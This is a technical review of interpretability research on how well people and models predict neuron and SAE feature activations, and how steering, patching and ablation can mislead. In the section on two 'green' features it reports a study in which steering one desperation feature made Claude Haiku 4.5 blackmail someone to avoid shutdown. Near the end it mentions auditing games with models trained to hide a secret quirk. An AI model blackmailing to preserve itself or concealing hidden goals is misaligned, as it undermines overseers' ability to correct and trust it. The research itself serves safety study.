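The drop doesn't prove that the real units are polysemantic. If a unit responds weakly to weak instances of the same thing, the difference between two ordinary photographs may be hard to see. Whatever the cause, the high scores in the original test are weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit's response to most photographs.

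The researchers also looked for properties that indicate which units people find easy to predict. Units that are active on fewer images weren't noticeably easier, and neither were units whose activity is concentrated in one part of the image.

### Neurons and dictionary directions

A test that people can pass by matching pictures doesn't require them to understand the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues describe a way to automate such a test in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). A program measures how similar the test images look to the examples, and a classifier uses these similarities to choose between the test images. Its results closely track people's scores, although it doesn't use any interpretation of the unit.

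Colin and colleagues also point out that people can often rely on the object's category. If a neuron responds to scales, the images that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least might show dogs. Someone who chooses the fish will be right without noticing the scales. The researchers tried to prevent this by taking the low-activation images from the same ImageNet categories as the high-activation ones, or from slightly broader categories when there weren't enough images.

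Their main question was whether neurons are the right units to study. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that excited it most and used a method called non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions in the activations of its layer:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each row of A contains the layer's activations for one piece of data, the columns of D are the ten directions, and Z gives the strength of each direction. None of the numbers can be negative. This method learns a dictionary, as an SAE does, but the directions aren't SAE features. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest on the 300 images, then gave people the two-photograph test for either the neuron or the direction. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully.

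| Network and test | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the directions in all three experiments. Matching the categories changed the scores only a little. People may not have relied much on categories, or they may still have been able to do so after the matching. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues think the matching only partly solved the problem.

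This is good evidence that the strongest images for a direction have more in common than the strongest images for a neuron. But the method makes that result more likely, because it picks out the most common pattern among the neuron's top images. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction might respond only to cats, which would make it easier to recognise. The study also didn't include random directions, which gave coherent lists in BERT. And since its test images again came from the extremes, it doesn't show whether people can predict a direction's weaker responses any better than a neuron's.

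The choice of unit also affected the comparison between networks. People found ResNet-50 and VGG16 about equally easy when they studied neurons, but did 3.6 points better on ResNet-50 when they studied directions. The finding that larger networks are no easier to understand may therefore apply only to their neurons, though two networks are too few to tell.

### Predicting the response square by square

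In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to do more than choose between two pictures. They adapted Bills and colleagues' correlation score to images by dividing each photograph into 16 squares, which replace tokens.

In a small study published in September 2026, 16 people gave usable answers about two SAE features from a model that had processed photographs of birds. For each feature, they saw five photographs with the feature's activation in every square marked low, medium or high. They wrote down what the feature seemed to respond to, then predicted the level in each square of ten new photographs. Five of these strongly activated the feature and five were random. The language model Gemma did the same task using written captions of the squares.

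| Feature | People's average correlation | Gemma's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most people correctly named branches and water but had more trouble predicting the activations. One person could clearly tell the low squares for water from the medium ones, but couldn't tell medium from high. They may have named the feature correctly without learning what makes it respond more strongly to one stretch of water than another.

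Gemma did better than the people on both features, but two features are too few to show that models are generally better at this. The features were also among the most active ones, and each had an obvious subject. In six cases, the feature was not active in any square of the new photograph. Gemma recognised four of these cases, and seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them.

Chiaburu and colleagues then used Gemma to test up to 200 features in each of 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which leave out much of what is visible, so they don't necessarily mean that the features have no clear meaning. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average fell to about zero, which shows that the captions did contain useful information.

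The study also gives a reason not to judge features by how similar their examples look. The researchers calculated a "monosemanticity score", which is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Across the 27 combinations, this score had no clear relationship with how well Gemma could predict activations. Both measures were averaged over many features, though, so they could still be related across the individual features of a single SAE.

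### Pairs of pictures that look alike

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) used the most demanding version of the two-picture test. Each pair of photographs was more alike in an image model's representation than 99% of random pairs, but one photograph activated a particular SAE feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. Two photographs of similar birds might differ only in the colour of their tails, so knowing that the feature responds to birds wouldn't help someone predict which photograph activates it more.

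They tested 1,000 features, with five pairs each, in eight combinations of dataset and image model. The reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, received different kinds of evidence about each feature. The table shows its scores with the image model DINOv3 on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet, as well as its average scores across all eight combinations.

| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet | Average of eight |
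|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Readers who saw only the top examples were right about two-thirds of the time, a k of about 0.34 with guessing as the baseline. Borowski and colleagues found a much higher k, 0.84, for photographs. The two studies used different readers, units and examples, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a lower score when readers can no longer answer correctly by matching the general subject.

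Adding low-activation images helped most, by about five points on average, probably because they can rule out some of the properties that the top examples share. If the low-activation images also show birds in flight, the feature probably doesn't respond to flight. The DAX and MED version of Wason's puzzle helped people in a similar way.

The written descriptions did worst, although the same model had written them from the top examples. In a smaller test on 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote descriptions from all three kinds of image. It scored 67.1% with these descriptions and 72.9% with the images themselves. As with GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, reducing the examples to a phrase lost some of the useful information.

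The *reconstructions* are a new kind of generated input. Gu and colleagues take a photograph that activates the feature, raise or lower the feature inside the image model, and use a second network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The reader can then compare a version with more of the feature to one with less. For one feature, the top and low-activation examples suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have encoded the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. In the reconstructions, raising the feature turned the tail white.

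Adding reconstructions to the other images improved the score in seven of the eight combinations, by about one point on average. The score fell slightly for ImageNet with DINOv3. With 5,000 pairs per combination, a one-point gain in any single case could easily be noise, but the consistency suggests a small real benefit.

Reconstructions can also mislead. When Gu and colleagues ran them back through the image model, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time, so a picture meant to show more of a feature can contain less of it.

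## Whether changing the unit changes behaviour as its examples suggest

Even someone who could predict a unit's response to every sentence might not know what the unit does. Its incoming weights determine when it responds, and its outgoing weights determine how that response affects the rest of the network. In an SAE, a row of W_enc determines when a feature is active, and a column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

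The inputs that activate a unit can differ from the unit's effect on the output because a language model predicts the next word. After "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees", the next word is more likely to be "and" than another temperature. A unit that responds to oven temperatures might therefore make words like "until", "minutes" and "golden" more likely. If we turned it up in a sentence about the weather, the model might start writing about waiting for something to brown, without mentioning a temperature. The label "oven temperatures" would describe the unit's inputs correctly but be a poor guide to steering.

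*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Turning it up, however, made the model more likely to write about war. The two facts make sense together if the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based on either fact alone would miss this possible role.

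### Describing a unit by its effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing a unit without looking at what excites it. The first multiplies the unit's direction v by the matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales v as the model would. The highest scores in w go to the tokens the unit promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. This calculation, called the logit lens, requires no text. The second method fixes the unit's activation at a high value while the model reads 32 short random passages, and finds the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini turned each list of tokens into a description.

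The researchers compared these with ordinary descriptions based on top-activating examples, for about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and the description passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers increased the activation of the unit, and separately of two random units, while the model wrote. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

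The ordinary descriptions usually did better than the output-based ones on the input test and worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based methods. For features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, they led the judge to the right texts on the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9%. Combining the methods generally worked best on both tests, but the output score for residual-stream features was still only about 66%, which is what a judge would score by knowing the answer for about half of the features and guessing on the rest.

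Some of these failures may not be due to inaccurate descriptions. If turning up a feature makes the model write something vague or garbled, the judge can't match that text to even a perfect description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

They also compared example-based and logit-lens descriptions by hand for 100 features. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar, and in 23 the logit-lens description was a broader version of the example-based one. In another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, like business and war. The remaining 13 had no clear connection. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

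Looking at a feature's effects can also reveal activating inputs that a corpus search missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which Neuronpedia had never recorded as active, and built new inputs based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These inputs activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. However, in nearly three-quarters of the successful cases, the input was a single token after the marker that begins every text. This shows that the features can respond, but it is little evidence of what they would do in ordinary writing.

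### Choosing features to steer with

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the difference between inputs and effects to explain why steering with SAE features often disappoints. They took the 20 tokens that each feature most promotes according to the logit lens and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures whether turning up the feature really makes the model predict tokens on the list. After the neutral prompt "In my experience," they turned the feature up and calculated

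P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. For a highly ranked token the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly how much more probable that token becomes.

In a test of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third had the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both.

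A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of only 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the topic. Turning it up strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". The description "the word primary" is accurate, but anyone who expected the model to write "primary" would have called the intervention a failure. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. None of the tokens that activated it most were words for hair, but turning it up made the model describe a girl with messy hair.

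When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. This test is partly circular, because a feature gets a high output score for promoting the same tokens the test counts. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B.

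| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their selected features with AxBench's original figures. Selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over their own rerun. The selected features also cover fewer concepts. Leaving out a concept's only feature when it has a low output score raises the average without helping anyone steer towards that concept. Still, it clearly helped to know what a feature does to the output, which its examples alone would not have revealed.

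Statistical rankings of features have a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features didn't consistently work better. Replacing the lower half of the chosen set with random picks from nearby ranks sometimes improved the results.

### Two features for green

Two features can have similar examples and promote similar tokens, yet affect the model differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two such features in one of Anthropic's models. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both were active on the word "green", mostly in computer code, and promoted words for green. Both were also active when the model had to give the colour of grass in one word. Turning down one changed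 the answer to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect.

Goel and colleagues then looked at which later features each of the two influences, giving more weight to features that are often active together. The feature that had no effect on the answer influenced features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that stand for colours on web pages. The other influenced features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore tested the first feature on a different question, asking the model for the hex value of green, and found that it did have a causal role there. Turning it down changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

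To test the method more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group could change the model's response to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the score was the average position of the right one, where 0 means first and 1 means last. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
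|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, these scores would put the right feature between second and third place on average, so the problem remains largely unsolved. There were also only ten groups. Because the researchers chose features that looked alike, the score for examples, which was close to guessing, doesn't show that examples are equally unhelpful when the features are more distinct.

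The distinction between features for acting on a concept and features for discussing it can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features apparently related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The model normally refuses, and only one of the features made it blackmail when turned up. That feature was also the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation.

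### Why watching the model is not enough

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing a unit can leave its effect completely open. Suppose two numbers inside a model, a and b, are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output is always equal to them. The model might compute its output in any of these ways:

| Formula for the output | Output when a = b = 2 | Effect of raising only a by 1 |
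|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | 0 |
| a | 2 | +1 |
| 5b − 4a | 2 | −4 |

No collection of ordinary prompts can distinguish the three formulas, because they differ only when a and b differ. The proof extends this to real networks. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, those observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The same is true of anything we can calculate from the observations, including correlations and lists of top-activating examples.

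The result assumes that we know only the activations and outputs. A researcher who has the model can also calculate the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each small change. Guo and colleagues define an intervention's *attribution* as

α = average of (change to the activations · gradient of the output)

over the prompts. Their main theorem explains why α can differ from ρ, the effect we would predict by fitting a straight line to the observations. The difference comes from three sources:

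- The line may have the wrong slope because the output responds unevenly across prompts.
- Other things may rise and fall with the unit in ordinary text but stay put when we change only the unit.
- The change may be largest on the prompts where the model is unusually sensitive, or unusually insensitive.

If the output equals b, the second source explains the whole gap. The line predicts that raising a will have an effect of 1, because b normally rises with a, but the actual effect is 0. The third source can matter for ablation, which removes more from some prompts than from others, but not for steering by a fixed amount.

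Guo and colleagues measured these quantities for features from four language models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. For the features they selected, the attribution was typically 3–5% as large as the effect predicted from observation. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the line. The line scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

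The theorem may be less limiting for someone with a large corpus. Guo and colleagues compared at most 11 prompts at a time, so almost any intervention would push the activations in a direction they hadn't observed. But more text doesn't remove the second source of error. If every recipe that mentions an oven temperature also mentions a dish, adding more recipes like these won't separate the effects of the two.

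### A bridge, a coffee and a coffin

Changing a unit sometimes affects behaviour as its examples suggest. Anthropic reported in 2024 that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on pictures of the bridge and on mentions of it in several languages, including Japanese and Greek. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) presents experiments like this as a way to verify what a feature means.

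The agreement is good evidence that strong activation has something to do with the bridge, since the two tests could easily have given different results. It is less informative about weak activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Steering at ten times the feature's maximum can't resolve this objection, because it tests only extreme activation.

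*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. A layer 18 feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as expected. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink, and turning it down removed coffee from an answer about a Swedish breakfast.

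Another feature, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues turned it down and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", which it had written before. This effect matched the inputs that activated the feature, so both tests supported the same correction to the description.

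In other cases the mismatch is harder to explain. A feature for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at one strength and to tennis at twice that strength. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. Turning up a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

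Ronge and colleagues take these cases as signs that steering is fragile. They may be right, but each result comes from comparing individual texts sampled with a fixed random seed, and almost any disturbance can change which sport a model names. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each steering strength would show whether the feature was already raising it when the model wrote "soccer". The researchers also chose their cases to show that failures exist, so we can't tell from the study how common failures are.

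### A patch that creates the effect it finds

A successful intervention can be misleading too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how patching can make a model seem to use a direction to carry certain information when it never does.

Suppose part of a model contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it mentions the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it. x₂ is 0 on both prompts, though it would make the model output "Paris" if it were positive. The model's answer comes from somewhere else in the model.

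Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the Eiffel Tower prompt, A, into the Colosseum prompt, B. The rule is

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v

Here v·A is 1/√2 and v·B is −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1).

| | x₁ (nothing reads it) | x₂ (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum after the patch | 0 | 1 |

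The patch has used the difference in x₁ to switch on x₂, and the model may now output Paris as the Colosseum's city. Patching x₁ alone would do nothing because nothing in the model uses it, and neither would patching x₂ alone, because it is 0 on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal direction v makes v seem to encode the landmark's city, but it works only because v combines x₁, which differs between the prompts, with x₂, which can change the answer.

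This is a particular danger when a program searches for the direction with the strongest patching effect, because such mixtures score well. The paper found one in an MLP layer of a language model choosing which of two names should come next, although earlier work suggested that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The same search also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed was part of the model's method, so patching along a direction can also give correct results. The paper argues that the illusion is likely in MLP layers because their output matrix maps many directions in neuron activations to zero.

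### When ablation finds nothing

The opposite error is to conclude that a unit doesn't matter because ablating it has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work that found that later parts of a model can act as backups, which are normally inactive but become active when an earlier part stops working. Suppose a unit adds 3 to the score for the right answer. If we ablate it and a backup adds 2.5, the score falls by only 0.5 and the unit looks unimportant. Holding the later parts at their usual values during the ablation would show the full drop of 3.

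Ablation also can't reveal anything about a unit that is already at zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small artificial model that represents 32 known properties with eight numbers. To fit them in, the model sometimes gives two properties opposite directions. If "hot" and "cold" are opposite in this way, a single SAE feature can lie exactly along the line they share. But SAE features can't be negative, so a feature that points towards "hot" is zero on cold inputs. Ablating the feature on those inputs changes nothing, but steering the model's activations in the opposite direction makes the model behave as if the input were cold. Bal found five such pairs, where the same feature had no effect under ablation and a strong, specific effect under steering.

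In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 features whose directions matched a real property did not activate when that property was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. In GPT-2, one of seven matching features had this problem, but seven is too few to estimate how common it is in language models.

### Too strong, or right only on average

Researchers often steer with activations far above any that the model produces on ordinary text. Most language models rescale their internal state before each layer reads it, so adding a very large vector can shrink the rest of the state. If the state has a length of 10 and we add a vector of length 90 at right angles to it, rescaling the total back to 10 leaves the original content with a length of only 1.1. The model then responds almost entirely to the added vector. This may partly explain why strongly steered models repeat one word.

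The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that steering becomes less informative about a feature's ordinary behaviour as it gets stronger. The gradient predicted the effect of very small changes almost perfectly. When they steered by the feature's maximum activation, it still predicted the right direction for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Steering that strongly can still show what a feature is able to do, but it isn't reliable evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

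Fluent output doesn't guarantee that the steering strength is suitable either. Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic identified a safe range for steering by checking that the model still did well on a general knowledge test, but the model would also do well if steering the feature had no effect.

An average effect can also make steering look reliable when it backfires on many prompts. If steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 20 percentage points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on another 30, the average rises by 8 points. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, reports that the average effect of a steering vector related to gun rights increased smoothly with steering strength. However, the effect went the wrong way on a significant share of prompts. In another case, an SAE feature seemed important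 for a task with two names, but it was involved only when the names came in one order. Plotting the effect on each prompt would reveal both problems.

### What a failed intervention refutes

An intervention tests a claim about how changing a particular unit in a particular way affects behaviour on particular prompts. If behaviour doesn't change as predicted, that is evidence against the claim, but the description based on examples may still be correct.

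| Result | Counts against the claim that | Could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the oven unit changes nothing | the model needs the unit on these prompts | a backup took over, or the unit was silent |
| Turning it up produces no oven temperatures | the unit makes the model write about them | the unit detects them and predicts what follows |
| Patching it doesn't change the answer | this unit alone determines the answer | other units carry the same information |

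The unit may still respond to oven temperatures despite these results. But they are evidence against using it to control the model's recipes, unless a different steering strength or set of prompts works better. A failure is more informative if the same method works on a unit whose role is already known, because this rules out a broken experiment. It is even more informative if several methods fail, because a backup component that hides the effect of ablation might not stop steering from working.

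### Do interpretability tools help predict behaviour?

The tests so far concern single units. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reading a model's activations helps someone predict how changing the prompt will change the model's behaviour.

They began by looking for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B was given code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were apparently the cause.

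From thousands of such experiments, the researchers made claims that a certain edit would change how often a certain behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Another AI model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

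- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* is a system trained to describe an activation in words.
- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their descriptions.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each number is the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

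| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. It made no difference to allow more tool calls, show more tokens, or have Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

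The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. It usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The main difficulty seems to be that the tools show what is present in the activations but not what causes what. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the relevant cause for only 0.6% of the true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked. In one earlier trial, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's output was about listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing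 the default wouldn't matter.

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and an investigator tries to discover it. The training leaves conspicuous traces, and investigators have succeeded by looking at what is active when the model begins its reply and picking out anything that doesn't appear in the conversation. Ordinary behaviour offers no such clue, because its cause is usually in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

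Predictors without tools already did fairly well, and nobody knows how much better a perfect tool could do. The researchers banned steering and patching, reasoning that these would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. So the null result applies only to tools that read activations.

Of the three tools, only the SAE relies on example inputs, through feature descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues took from Neuronpedia. The other two were trained to describe activations in words without anyone collecting a unit's top examples, and they did no better. Replacing example-based descriptions with another way of reading activations was therefore not enough to help. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test SAE descriptions based on each feature's effects, which would at least give the predictor some information about what the feature does.
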